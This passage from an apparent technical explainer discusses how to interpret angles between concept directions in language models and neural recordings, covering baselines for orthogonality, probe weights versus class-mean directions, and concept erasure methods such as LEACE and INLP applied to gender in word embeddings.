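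A test in the language model Gemma-2B used 593 groups of nouns and 364 groups of verbs from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. After whitening, the cosines were close to 0, as predicted.

Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues countered in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that random data give similar results, because whitening a high-dimensional space makes almost everything almost orthogonal. They ran the original code on lists of unrelated words, such as "toaster" and "penguin", and the plots looked much the same. Random, untrained unembedding vectors also reproduced the pattern. Words for joy were spread around 0 on the sadness axis, although opposites should have negative values there.

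*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* also gives a theoretical argument that if a model has at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening can make all its token vectors exactly orthogonal, and then any invented hierarchy passes the test. For example, with six tokens, a to f, the "bleggs" could be a, b and c, and the only "lant" could be a. If a concept's vector is the average of its tokens, "blegg" is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 0, 0, 0) and "lant" is (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Subtracting "blegg" from "lant" gives (⅔, −⅓, −⅓, 0, 0, 0), whose inner product with "blegg" is 0. Gemma-2B has far more tokens than dimensions, so the argument holds only approximately for it.

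Park replied that the joy and sadness plot did not use an estimated joy vector. When both vectors were estimated from the critics' word lists, their cosine was 0.22, ten standard deviations above chance in Gemma's 2,048 dimensions. Park accepted that the original experiments lacked baselines, and the later version of the paper added several.

The first baseline replaces the true parent concept with a random one, and the cosines are then far from 0. This is expected because, if w and p are unrelated vectors of equal length, the difference w − p contains −p, so its cosine with p is −1/√2, or about −0.71. High dimensionality alone therefore doesn't explain a value near 0 in this test.

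The second baseline shuffled the token vectors, so that each concept became a random set of words but "mammal" was still a subset of "animal". The cosines stayed near 0, as in the blegg example, so the critics were right on this point. Park and colleagues then estimated each concept from a separate random 70 percent of its words, so the parent's set no longer contained all of the child's words. With shuffled vectors, the cosine moved to about −0.2, close to the −0.24 expected from orthogonal token vectors when a child has half of its parent's words. With the real vectors, it stayed near 0.

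This result supports the claim about parents and children. But the critique still applies to other parts of the theory, such as the prediction that "animal" is orthogonal to the difference between "bird" and "mammal", because unrelated vectors would pass that test too. The same objection applies to *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which interprets near-zero inner products after whitening as a sign that concepts are approximately separable.

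Nava and Wyart offer a different explanation for the parent-child result. They built artificial embeddings assuming only that words co-occur less often the farther apart they are in WordNet. Differences between child and parent were nearly orthogonal to the parent in these embeddings too, while a shuffled-parent baseline was far from 0. Their broader conclusions held for Gemma with and without whitening. The orthogonality can therefore be real, meaning that chance doesn't explain it, without any mechanism dedicated to hierarchies.

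### When there is no direction to measure

A fitting procedure returns a direction even if the category is absent. That direction is only noise, so in a high-dimensional space it is usually close to 90° from every other direction. Park and colleagues found that shuffled vectors for sibling concepts, such as "mammal" and "bird", were nearly orthogonal. These vectors did not generalize: held-out words had projections near 0 on their own concept's shuffled vector, compared with about 1 on the real one.

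The split-half cosines show the difference, as these invented values for a layer with 4,096 units illustrate:

| Situation | Split-half cosine, category 1 | Split-half cosine, category 2 | Cosine between them | Corrected cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both present, orthogonal | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Both present, aligned but noisy | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Category 1 absent | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.01 | Meaningless |

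In the last row, the formula gives 0.11, but the split-half cosine of 0.01 is within the range expected by chance. It could just as easily have been −0.01, which has no real square root. An analyst should therefore check that both directions are reproducible before interpreting the angle between them.

If a few components dominate the noise, an absent category's direction follows those components instead, as in Case D. The estimates from two halves then point the same way only about half the time, so a single split could give a cosine near 1 or −1.

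A reproducible direction can still reflect a confound, as with the probe that may have detected datasets instead of kinds of reasoning. A split-half cosine near 0 does not prove that a category is absent, because a category can be present without having a direction, like c in Case C.

### Maps of self and prey in the human hippocampus

*Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (Chericoni, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compares a measured alignment with several baselines. The researchers recorded 726 neurons in 21 epilepsy patients who used a joystick to chase prey around a screen. They divided the screen into 36 squares and calculated each neuron's average firing rate when the player's avatar ("self") was in each square. They did the same for the prey that the player caught (the "chosen" prey), for the other prey and, in some patients, for a predator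 and for the player's gaze.

The first ten principal components of the self maps explained 70.7 percent of the variance in those maps but only 12.4 percent in the chosen-prey maps. The alignment index with self was 0.15 for the chosen prey, 0.12 for the unchosen prey, 0.17 for the predator and 0.24 for gaze.

To find the chance level, they drew 1,000 random ten-dimensional subspaces from the combined covariance of the two sets of maps. The real indices were lower than almost all the random ones, so they concluded that the subspaces were more orthogonal than expected by chance. This conclusion depends heavily on the baseline, because random subspaces spread evenly over all 726 dimensions would give an index of about 0.02, and 0.15 would then look like clear alignment. The covariance-based baseline is more realistic because 36 positions can fill only a small part of the space.

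But maps made of pure noise could pass the same test. If the noise in the self and prey maps were independent, each set would occupy its own random subspace, and the index would again be about 0.02. Random subspaces drawn from the combined covariance would overlap with both sets and score much higher. The test therefore can't distinguish orthogonal maps from absent ones, so we need other evidence that the maps exist. In a separate model of each neuron's firing, 29.5 percent of neurons tracked the avatar's position and 26.3 percent tracked the chosen prey's, compared with 5 percent expected by chance.

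Chericoni and colleagues also computed a noise ceiling for individual neurons. The average similarity between a neuron's self map and its chosen-prey map was 0.13, compared with 0.22 between maps of the same agent from two halves of the data. Since the ceiling comes from half the trials, the full-data correction above applies. It raises the chosen-prey similarity from 0.13 to about 0.36 and the unchosen-prey similarity from 0.04 to about 0.12. These figures are rough because the similarity score combines a correlation with two other comparisons, but they suggest that the self and chosen-prey maps are less orthogonal than the raw value implies.

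A third comparison was inconclusive. In 48 percent of 500 random splits, the covariance of the self maps in one half resembled that in the other half more than it resembled the covariance of the chosen-prey maps. This would be expected if self and prey differed no more than two measurements of self. But the self and prey maps came from the same trials, while the two sets of self maps came from different trials, so shared noise could have made self and prey look more alike than they are.

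The researchers also trained a linear classifier to tell from activity whether the avatar was on the left or right of the screen, then applied it to the prey's position. It was right 73 percent of the time for the chosen prey and 32 percent for the unchosen prey. Both results differed clearly from the 50 percent expected by chance, and for the unchosen prey the classifier usually picked the wrong side. The researchers interpret this as evidence that the maps are related despite lying in largely separate subspaces.

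The players' movements may also explain some of this. During a chase, the avatar and the chosen prey are often on the same side of the screen, so the labels "self on the left" and "chosen prey on the left" partly cover the same moments and the same spikes. If the unchosen prey tends to be on the other side, the classifier's answers would be reversed for it. One could rule this out by testing the classifier only on moments when the avatar is on the left and the prey is equally often on either side.

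## Interpreting a right angle between two categories

Even after an angle near 90° has passed the checks for chance and noise, its meaning depends on which directions the analyst compared. Every category has an encoding direction, in which the representation moves when the category changes, and a reading direction, which is the weight vector a linear probe uses to recover the category.

### Why a probe's weights point elsewhere

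For a category with two values, the encoding direction is δ, the difference between the two class averages. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the responses within a class, and assume it is the same for both classes. A probe with weights w moves the two averages wᵀδ apart, while its output varies within each class with a standard deviation of √(wᵀΣw). The ratio of these two numbers is largest when

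w = Σ⁻¹δ

or any positive multiple of it. The two directions coincide if the noise is equal in every direction, but it usually isn't.

Suppose unit 1 responds with c (+1 or −1) plus noise, and unit 2 responds with noise alone. The noise in each unit has a variance of 10, 9 of which is shared. Then δ = (2, 0), and the best weights are proportional to (10, −9). Unit 2 carries no information about c on its own, but subtracting it cancels most of the noise in unit 1. With Gaussian noise, unit 1 alone gives an accuracy of 62 percent and the weighted sum gives 77 percent. The encoding and reading directions are 42° apart.

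If the variance within a class is κ times as large in the noisiest direction as in the least noisy, the cosine between δ and Σ⁻¹δ can fall to 2√κ/(κ + 1). For κ = 100 this is 0.20, an angle of about 79°. The angle never reaches 90°, because the inner product δᵀΣ⁻¹δ is always positive.

Neuroscientists correct for this with a standard method from Haufe and colleagues, which multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs. In the example, that matrix has 11 and 10 on the diagonal and 9 elsewhere, and multiplying it by (10, −9) gives (29, 0), which correctly points along unit 1. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies the correction to magnetic recordings of brain activity, because decoders often cancel correlated noise by putting weight on sources that carry no relevant signal. *An Examination of Task‐Evoked fMRI Data Processing in Functional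 Connectivity* describes the correction as turning a backward model, which goes from data to label, into a forward model of how the data arise.

An analyst can also estimate the encoding direction without a classifier. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* builds its directions from averages of hidden states rather than from its probes' weights. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) recommends "encoding probes", which are regressions that predict the representation from properties of the input. An encoding probe can include several labels at once, which helps when the labels are correlated and a simple difference of averages would mix their effects.

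The choice between averages and probe weights matters most when someone compares two categories. Suppose unit 2 in the example also carries a second category, b, which is +1 or −1 and unrelated to c. The encoding directions are then (1, 0) for c and (0, 1) for b, so an analyst who compared averages would call the categories orthogonal. The best probe weights are proportional to (11, −9) for c and (−9, 11) for b. These are 169° apart, so comparing them would make the categories look like near-opposites.

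### What has to be orthogonal to what

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, worked out which of these angles matters for reading features, their term for any property of the input. They treat a layer's activations x as a sum in which feature i contributes its value zᵢ times an encoding vector aᵢ. A probe with reading vector bᵢ then returns

bᵢ·x = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σ zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ)

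where the sum covers all the other features. The probe is exact if bᵢ·aᵢ is 1 and every bᵢ·aⱼ is 0. So one feature's reading vector must be orthogonal to the other features' encoding vectors. The angle between two encoding vectors does not appear in the formula, and neither does the angle between two reading vectors.

For example, suppose "cat" has the encoding vector (1, 0) and "happy" has (0.8, 0.6), which are only 37° apart. The reading vectors (1, −4/3) and (0, 5/3) still recover both features perfectly, but they are more sensitive to noise. Each has length 5/3, so it multiplies the variance of any noise by 2.8, whereas a reading vector of length 1 would leave it unchanged.

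Garg and colleagues also constructed a stranger arrangement. It starts with vectors of length 1 that are all at right angles: one vector cᵢ for each feature, plus two more, p and q. Each feature's encoding vector is aᵢ = cᵢ + 3p, and its reading vector is bᵢ = cᵢ + 3q. Since p and q are orthogonal to each other and to every cᵢ, bᵢ·aⱼ = cᵢ·cⱼ, which is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, so every probe is exact. Yet each feature's encoding and reading vectors are 84° apart, while the encoding vectors of any two features are only 26° apart, and so are their reading vectors.

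| Example | Two encoding directions | Two reading directions | Encoding and reading of the same category | Reading of one, encoding of the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two units with shared noise | 90° | 169° | 39° | 129° |
| "Cat" and "happy" | 37° | 143° | 53° | 90° |
| The construction with p and q | 26° | 26° | 84° | 90° |

Only the last column shows whether one category interferes with reading another. In the first row it does, even though the encodings are orthogonal. The best probe for c picks up some interference from b because canceling the noise improves the reading more than removing that interference would.

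A trained probe probably would not reproduce the third row completely. No feature moves the activations along q, so the 3q in each reading vector only adds length, and the usual penalty on large weights would remove it. With many features, the shortest exact reading vectors are close to the cᵢ. The cᵢ are at right angles to one another even though the encodings are nearly parallel, so a large component shared by all the encodings can disappear from the probe weights.

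How freely such arrangements can be chosen depends on the vectors' lengths. Because bᵢ·aᵢ = 1, the cosine between a feature's two vectors is 1 divided by the product of their lengths. Garg and colleagues proved that if no vector is longer than 1 and the readings are exact, each feature's two vectors coincide and different features are orthogonal. This constraint loosens quickly as the maximum length increases. With lengths of up to 1.1, a feature's two vectors can be 34° apart, and the bound allows two encodings to be as close as 56°.

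Exact right angles are also unnecessary when few features are active at once. If at most five are active, with values between −1 and 1, inner products below 0.1 keep the total interference below 0.5. About 5,500 dimensions are enough for a million such features, by an argument about random vectors. A small but reliable cosine between one category's reading direction and another's encoding direction can therefore be harmless.

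### Moral concepts inferred from probe weights

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) used angles between probes to study how language models relate moral concepts. The six concepts come from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each concept, the study trained a linear probe on activations from the language model OLMo-2 1B to distinguish 32 moral sentences from 32 matched neutral ones.

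In the layers with stable estimates, the cosine between two moral concepts' probe weights averaged about 0.26 and was positive for every pair. Six non-moral categories, such as tense, topic and grammaticality, averaged 0.013 with the same method. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model's representations of the moral concepts are distinct but share a component.

These are angles between reading directions, and the study shows that a concept's direction depends on the method used to find it. The cosine between a concept's probe weights and its difference of averages was only 0.67 to 0.72. In the first layer, the average cosine between concepts was 0.22 for probe weights and 0.41 for differences of averages, so the encodings overlap more than the probes do. We would expect this if the probes partly cancel a shared component. We can't tell from either average whether the care probe responds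 to unfairness. Running each concept's probe on sentences about the other five would test that directly.

The choice of comparison sentences can itself create a shared component. When Reblitz-Richardson compared six non-moral categories with a single common set of neutral sentences, their average cosine rose to 0.53, twice the average for the moral concepts. Geometry predicts a value close to this. If three averages are unrelated and equally long, subtracting the third from each of the other two gives two differences with a cosine of exactly 0.5. The moral probes avoid this problem because each concept has its own neutral sentences.

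But the common component could be emotional charge, because moral sentences tend to be more emotional than neutral ones, whichever concept they illustrate. The non-moral categories don't rule this out, since only one of them, sentiment, concerns emotion. Reblitz-Richardson leaves this open.

For the larger OLMo-2 7B, Reblitz-Richardson re-estimated the directions from independent published vignettes, five per concept. The cosine between the old and new directions for the same concept was only 0.07 to 0.21. Different concepts within the original dataset had an average cosine of 0.41 at a nearby layer, using the same estimator. Five vignettes give a noisy direction, which lowers the cosine, but much of the similarity between concepts may come from how the original dataset's sentences were written.

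The study also tested whether the concepts form the two groups that the theory predicts, and found no evidence that they do. But there are only ten ways to split six concepts into two groups of three, so the lowest possible p-value was 0.10 and the test could not have reached significance at the 5 percent level.

### Orthogonal does not mean independent

Two categories can be related even when their directions are orthogonal, so knowing one may still reveal something about the other. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (Teneggi and Sulam, 2024) shows this for classifiers, whose output can depend on a concept even when their weights are orthogonal to the concept's direction. The paper proves that, in three or more dimensions, projections onto orthogonal directions can be statistically dependent, and projections onto non-orthogonal directions can be independent.

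One example uses points spread evenly over a unit sphere. The coordinate axes are at right angles, but a point's squared coordinates must add up to 1, so a large first coordinate means the others are small.

Two categories can have orthogonal directions and still predict each other if their labels are correlated. Suppose one category sets the first coordinate of a two-dimensional representation to +1 or −1, another sets the second in the same way, and the two labels agree for 90 percent of inputs. The directions are exactly orthogonal, but the projections onto them have a correlation of 0.8, and each projection predicts the other category with 90 percent accuracy.

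The second half of the proof keeps every vector at length 1, which is why it needs three dimensions. Without that restriction, four equally likely points in a plane are enough:

| Point | Projection onto (1, 0) | Projection onto (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −2) | 1 | −1 |
| (−1, 2) | −1 | 1 |
| (−1, −0.5) | −1 | −1 |

The two directions are 53° apart, but all four combinations of projections are equally common, so neither projection helps to predict the other.

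In general, the projections onto u and v have covariance uᵀΣv, where Σ is now the covariance of all the inputs. This equals zero for every orthogonal pair only if the data vary equally in all directions. Even then, zero covariance guarantees independence only for special distributions such as the Gaussian. If the data are uniform on a sphere, for example, the projections onto orthogonal directions are uncorrelated but still dependent. The angle describes how the system arranges the categories, whereas dependence also reflects how often they occur together in the inputs.

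### Why a system might keep categories apart

Orthogonal codes reduce interference, as in the speech models that keep the previous, current and next phone in separate directions. Johnston, Fine and colleagues studied this in monkeys that chose between two gambles, one on the left of a screen and one on the right (*Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization*, 2023). If neurons added both values along the same direction, a left offer worth 3 and a right offer worth 1 would produce the same total as the reverse.

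The directions for left and right need not be orthogonal to prevent this. Johnston and colleagues show that, without noise, a linear decoder can recover both values exactly as long as the directions are not parallel. With noise, the errors grow as the directions become more similar. If the cosine between them is ρ and the noise is equal in all directions, a decoder that would be exact without noise has 1/(1 − ρ²) times the noise variance it would have at a right angle.

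Similar directions also have a benefit. A decoder that has learned about value only from offers on the left picks up a share ρ of the signal when the offer appears on the right:

| Cosine between left and right codes | Noise variance when reading both offers | Share of the signal that transfers from left to right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 0.9 |
| 1 | Cannot separate the offers | 1 |

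At a cosine of 0.5, half the signal transfers and noise increases by a third. The recordings from 929 neurons in five reward-related brain regions are consistent with such a compromise. The similarity between the left and right codes was below the noise ceiling in every region, and above the level expected for unrelated codes in all but the posterior cingulate cortex. A classifier trained on left offers and tested on right offers had an error rate that almost exactly matched the theory's prediction and was below chance in every region.

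The evidence is weaker for the ventral striatum. A second measure tested whether the average responses to high and low offers on each side form a rectangle, as they would if value had the same direction on both sides. The ventral striatum showed no reliable departure from a rectangle, although its codes fell below the noise ceiling. The ceiling may be too high there because overlapping resamples share noise, or the 124 neurons recorded, the fewest of the five regions, may be too few to detect a departure.

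While the monkey looked at the second offer, that offer's value and the remembered value of the first were orthogonal in all five regions. But the researchers could not decode the remembered value in the ventral striatum, so the right angle there has no clear meaning.

To look for a link to mistakes, Johnston and colleagues also trained a decoder to tell which side had the better offer. In the orbitofrontal and posterior cingulate cortex, this decoder did worse on trials in which the monkey chose the worse offer. A decoder for whether the first or second offer was better did not do worse on those trials. This is consistent with the monkeys sometimes attaching a value to the wrong side, but the analysis used only 12 sessions, two of them from the posterior cingulate.

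*Orthogonal representations for robust context-dependent task performance in brains and neural networks* (Flesch, Juechems and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar link with behavior in people. Its 32 participants judged pictures of trees by branch density in one context and leaf density in the other. In three frontal and parietal regions, brain scans best matched a model that keeps the relevant feature in each context, compresses the irrelevant one, and places the two relevant features on perpendicular axes.

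Participants whose scans fit this model better also followed the correct rule in each context more closely. The rank correlations were 0.27, 0.36 and 0.38 in the three regions. A correlation of 0.38 means that the participant with the more orthogonal code also followed the rules more closely in about 69 percent of pairs. The study did not manipulate the codes, so a third factor such as attention could explain both.

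Compression can also make two tasks look orthogonal, because each discards the other's feature. A decoder trained on a feature in the task where it mattered did poorly on the same feature in the other task. In one prefrontal region its accuracy was somewhat above chance, but not significantly so after correction (p = 0.028, threshold 0.0125), so the irrelevant feature may have been weak rather than absent.

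Flesch and colleagues tested the benefits and drawbacks of orthogonal codes directly in artificial networks. Networks with small initial weights learned orthogonal codes, while those with large initial weights kept a higher-dimensional code that resembled the input. The large-weight networks learned up to ten times faster, but the small-weight networks were more robust to noisy inputs. They also kept their full accuracy with three of their six main components, whereas the large-weight networks needed eight of nine.

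### When orthogonality helps transfer

In the monkeys, the codes for a single category, value, were orthogonal across two contexts, which prevented a decoder trained in one context from working in the other. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) proves that a certain kind of transfer requires orthogonality, but between different categories, such as shape and color. A right angle between those keeps changes in color from affecting a shape probe.

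Their theorem covers categories with two values each and linear probes trained by gradient descent on some of the possible combinations of values. It assumes that the probes classify every combination correctly, including unseen ones, and give the same probabilities whichever permitted set of combinations they were trained on. Under these assumptions, the representation must be a sum of parts, one for each category, and the directions that encode different categories must be orthogonal.

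The proof connects this to the result of Garg and colleagues. Training of this kind converges on the boundary with the widest margin between the classes, which, together with the requirement of identical probabilities, makes each category's reading direction parallel to its encoding direction. Changing the color must not affect the shape probe, so the shape's reading direction is orthogonal to the color's encoding direction. The shape's encoding direction is parallel to its reading direction, so it is also orthogonal to the color's encoding direction. This conclusion does not apply to "cat" and "happy" because their reading and encoding directions differ.

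Real models only partly meet the conditions. In pretrained image models, the encoding directions of different categories had an average similarity of about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in a randomly initialized model. After whitening, a sum of one part per category explained 40 to 60 percent of the variance in the dimensions that the probes used. Models whose representations were closer to such a sum also classified unseen combinations more accurately, with probes trained on 10 percent of the combinations. That correlation doesn't involve the angles, so the argument that orthogonality itself improves generalization rests mainly on the theorem.

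### Training in one context and testing in another

A transfer test shows whether two contexts share a code for a category. The analyst trains a probe in context 1 and tests it, unchanged, in context 2. A second probe, trained and tested in context 2, shows how much was there to find. These invented results assume that the first probe is 95 percent accurate in its own context:

| Accuracy in context 2, probe trained there | Accuracy in context 2, probe from context 1 | AUC in context 2, probe from context 1 | Most likely explanation |
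|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94% | 0.99 | Shared code |
| 95% | 50% | 0.50 | Separate codes |
| 95% | 50% | 0.99 | Shared direction, shifted threshold |
| 95% | 6% | 0.01 | Shared direction, reversed |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | Category absent or unreadable in context 2 |

Training one probe on both contexts together cannot replace this test. If the two contexts encode the category in orthogonal directions, the sum of those directions can be used to detect the category in either context, so the combined probe can succeed even when the contexts share no code.

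Reblitz-Richardson found that the moral probes' directions transferred from the short statements they were trained on to stories about dilemmas, but their classification thresholds did not. The authority and loyalty probes classified the stories little better than chance, yet every concept's probe ranked a dilemma above its matched neutral sentence more than 95 percent of the time. Because the six directions have a common component, a probe could pass this ranking test by detecting moral content in general. A stricter test of the authority probe would be whether it ranks authority dilemmas above dilemmas about other concepts.

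Probes often transfer only partially. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* tested each of its probes for successful patching on 24 other reasoning tasks. In both language models, 587 of the 600 combinations scored above chance. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average AUC was 0.84 on new questions from the same task, 0.71 on other tasks of the same type and 0.65 on tasks of a different type. Some of the signal is therefore common to many tasks, but a shared confound, such as a state's position in the written reasoning, would also transfer.

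A probe can also fail to transfer because the noise changes. In the first two-unit example, the weights (10, −9) depend on noise that both units share. Suppose the noise in context 2 is independent between the units and has a variance of 100 in unit 2. The transferred probe's accuracy falls to 54 percent, although unit 1 still encodes c exactly as before. A probe that uses the difference of averages, (1, 0), is 62 percent accurate in both contexts. Testing both kinds of probe therefore helps distinguish a change in the code from a change in the noise.

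## Removing a subspace and testing what remains

The angle between two directions can't show whether the category also exists elsewhere in the representation. To test this, an analyst can remove the subspace thought to hold the category and train a new probe on what is left. If the probe still succeeds, the subspace did not hold the whole category.

To remove a direction v of length 1 from a response x, the analyst subtracts the projection, which gives x − (v·x)v. Removing (0, 1, 0) from Case B, for example, turns (10s, c, noise) into (10s, 0, noise), which carries no information about c. The full test takes five steps:

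1. Estimate the subspace from training data only.
2. Remove it from both the training and the test data.
3. Train new probes for the category on the altered training data, including at least one nonlinear probe, and score them on the altered test data.
4. Do the same for the content that should survive.
5. Repeat everything with random subspaces of the same dimension.

The old probe can't test what remains, because once its direction is removed, its weighted sum is the same for every input. It would fail even if the category were still easy to read. Removing random subspaces of the same size shows how much damage to expect regardless of which directions are removed.

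### When a linear probe can find nothing

Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that, after removal, no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than a constant guess if and only if all the classes have the same average response. This holds for any loss that is convex in the prediction, meaning that the loss of an average prediction is never higher than the average loss. Logistic regression and least squares both use such losses. The class averages are equal exactly when every unit has zero covariance with every label.

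One half of the proof assumes that every class has the same average response. Because the loss is convex, the average loss within each class is at least as high as the loss of that class's average prediction. A linear predictor's average prediction for a class is its prediction for the class's average response, so it is the same for every class. Always guessing that prediction therefore does at least as well as using the predictor.

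The other half assumes that no linear predictor can beat the best constant guess. The label z is 1 for a share p of the inputs and 0 for the rest, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of x over those two classes. For logistic regression, the best constant guess is p. If no weights improve on it, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights must be zero when all the weights are zero. That gradient is the average of (p − z)x, which equals p(1 − p)(m₀ − m₁), so the two class averages must be equal.

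The theorem limits the loss but not the accuracy, so a cut placed by hand can still label 75 percent of the inputs correctly in Case C.

The theorem also explains why Sahoo and colleagues' main control, which made the class averages equal, was bound to reduce their probe to chance.

If the analyst replaces x with Px + b, where P is a matrix, the difference between the class averages becomes P(m₁ − m₀). Linear probes therefore fail exactly when P(m₁ − m₀) = 0. For any number of classes, the condition is PΣ_XZ = 0, where Σ_XZ contains the covariances between units and labels. With k classes, the differences between averages span at most k − 1 directions, so removing more than k − 1 directions is never necessary.

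Many matrices satisfy the condition. Belrose and colleagues derived the one that changes the responses least, measured by mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average response, W whitens the data, Q projects onto the columns of WΣ_XZ, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. For two classes with difference δ = m₁ − m₀ and overall covariance Σ, this simplifies to

r(x) = x − δ · wᵀ(x − μ) / (wᵀδ), with w = Σ⁻¹δ

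The eraser therefore uses both directions from the previous section. The reading direction w determines how much it subtracts, and it subtracts that amount along the encoding direction δ.

### A worked example

Suppose two equally common classes are Gaussian, and their means differ by (1, 0) across two units. Within each class, each unit has a variance of 1, and the covariance between them is 0.8. The best probe, given by the formula for the reading direction, has weights proportional to (1, −0.8). It separates the class means by 1/√(1 − 0.8²) = 1.67 standard deviations, so its accuracy is Φ(0.83), or 80 percent.

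| What the analyst removes | Accuracy of a new linear probe | Mean squared change to the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 0 |
| The best probe's direction, (1, −0.8) | 59% | 0.37 |
| The difference between averages, (1, 0), by ordinary projection | 50% | 1.25 |
| The difference between averages, with the LEACE formula | 50% | 0.61 |
| The best probe's direction, then the next probe's | 50% | 2.25 |

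After the analyst removes (1, −0.8), only the direction (0.8, 1) is left. The class averages still differ by 0.8 along it, and the standard deviation is √2.92 = 1.71, so they are 0.47 standard deviations apart. A second round of removal brings the accuracy down to chance, but only by deleting everything the two units contained.

Ordinary projection sets unit 1 to zero. The LEACE formula replaces it with 0.8 times unit 2, the best linear estimate of unit 1 that doesn't depend on the class. A new probe would find the same information in both versions, because unit 2 is intact and the new value of unit 1 adds nothing to it. But if a later stage of the network depends on the two units rising and falling together, the LEACE version should disturb it less.

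### Gender in word embeddings

The best-known failure of subspace removal concerns word embeddings, which represent each word by a fixed vector. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues measured a word's gender bias by its projection onto the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". They then took the first principal component of ten such differences as a gender direction and removed it from the vector of every word that is not inherently gendered. In 2018, Zhao and colleagues trained new embeddings, GN-GloVe, that concentrated gender information in the last coordinate so that users could drop that coordinate. Both methods substantially reduced the bias by the 2016 measure.

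Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested what remained. They labeled words as male or female by their bias in the original embeddings and left out inherently gendered words such as "mother". They sorted the 1,000 most biased words into two clusters without using the labels, and checked how well the clusters matched gender. They also trained a nonlinear classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most biased words and tested it on the other 4,000.

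| Embeddings | Clusters match gender, before | After | Classifier accuracy, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender direction removed (2016 method) | 99.9% | 92.5% | 98.25% | 88.88% |
| GN-GloVe (2018 method) | 100% | 85.6% | 98.65% | 96.53% |

For GN-GloVe, "before" means ordinary GloVe embeddings trained on the same text. The clustering result is more striking because an algorithm without gender labels still split the words almost entirely by gender. Gonen and Goldberg explain that removing one direction barely changes the similarities between most words. For example, "nurse" moves away from explicitly female words but stays close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

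These were the most biased words in the vocabulary, so the figures would probably be lower for ordinary words. Because the classifier was nonlinear, its accuracy doesn't show whether a linear probe would also have found gender.

In *Null It Out* (2020), Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues removed ten hand-picked directions, such as "woman" minus "man", and found that a linear classifier could still tell male from female words with 80.7 percent accuracy. By the theorem, this can happen because the difference between the averages of all the male and female words need not lie in the span of those ten directions.

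"Null It Out" introduces iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which learns the directions from the data. It trains a linear classifier, removes the classifier's direction, trains another on what is left, and continues until no classifier beats guessing. Linear accuracy fell from 100 percent to 54.4 percent after ten rounds and 49.3 percent after 35. After 35 rounds, the overlap between clusters and gender had fallen from 100 percent to 0.31 percent.

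A small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0 percent accuracy. A profession's original bias still predicted how many of its neighbors had the same bias, although the correlation fell from 0.852 to 0.734. INLP therefore fixed the clustering problem without completely removing gender.

Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. But in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) removed only the difference between the male and female averages, and this single projection worked as well against linear classifiers as 10 to 15 rounds of INLP. The number of rounds therefore doesn't measure the dimension of the category's subspace. In the worked example, too, INLP needs two rounds although only one direction encodes the category.

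INLP takes longer because it removes the directions a classifier uses to read the category. On the embeddings, that classifier was a support vector machine, which finds the widest gap between the classes, so its direction depends mainly on the points near the boundary. Haghighatkhah and colleagues point out that after this direction is removed, the points deeper inside each class may still have different averages.

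INLP's extra rounds also raised the correlation between the embeddings' similarities and human judgments from 0.373 to 0.489. This improvement had little to do with gender, though it looked like a benefit of removing it. Removing the difference between averages left the correlation at 0.373, and when Haghighatkhah and colleagues also removed random directions, they got the same improvement as INLP.

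Removing a category takes out more dimensions when the category has many values. Belrose and colleagues removed part of speech, which had 18 tags, from the representations of the language model BERT. Their formula reduced the representation's dimension by 17. Twenty rounds of INLP reduced it by 360, and a linear classifier could still predict the tags better than always guessing the most common one.

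### When removal damages other content

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe can depend on content other than the category, even when the category's own coordinate separates the classes perfectly.

Suppose a representation has one coordinate for a person's profession and one for gender. For women, the two coordinates are either (0.5, 1) or (−0.5, 3), equally often, and for men both signs are flipped. The sign of the second coordinate identifies gender perfectly. But the linear classifier that leaves the widest gap between women and men depends on the points closest to the boundary, (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, −1), so its weights are (0.5, 1) instead of (0, 1).

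Removing that direction turns (−0.5, 3) into (−1.6, 0.8), and its opposite into (1.6, −0.8). Gender is still perfectly readable in half of the examples. The profession coordinate now also depends on gender, which accounts for 1.2 of the 1.6. A later stage that used only the profession coordinate ignored gender before the removal, but would now use it without any change to its weights. Kumar, Tan and Sharma also proved that enough further rounds can destroy all the information in the representation.

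The averages for women and men in this example are (0, 2) and (0, −2), so removing their difference would delete only the gender coordinate. But if the gender and profession labels are correlated, for example because most of the nurses in the data are women, the difference between the averages includes part of the difference between nurses and other people. Any method that achieves linear guardedness on those data must remove that part too. Balancing the data so that each profession has the same share of women avoids this problem.

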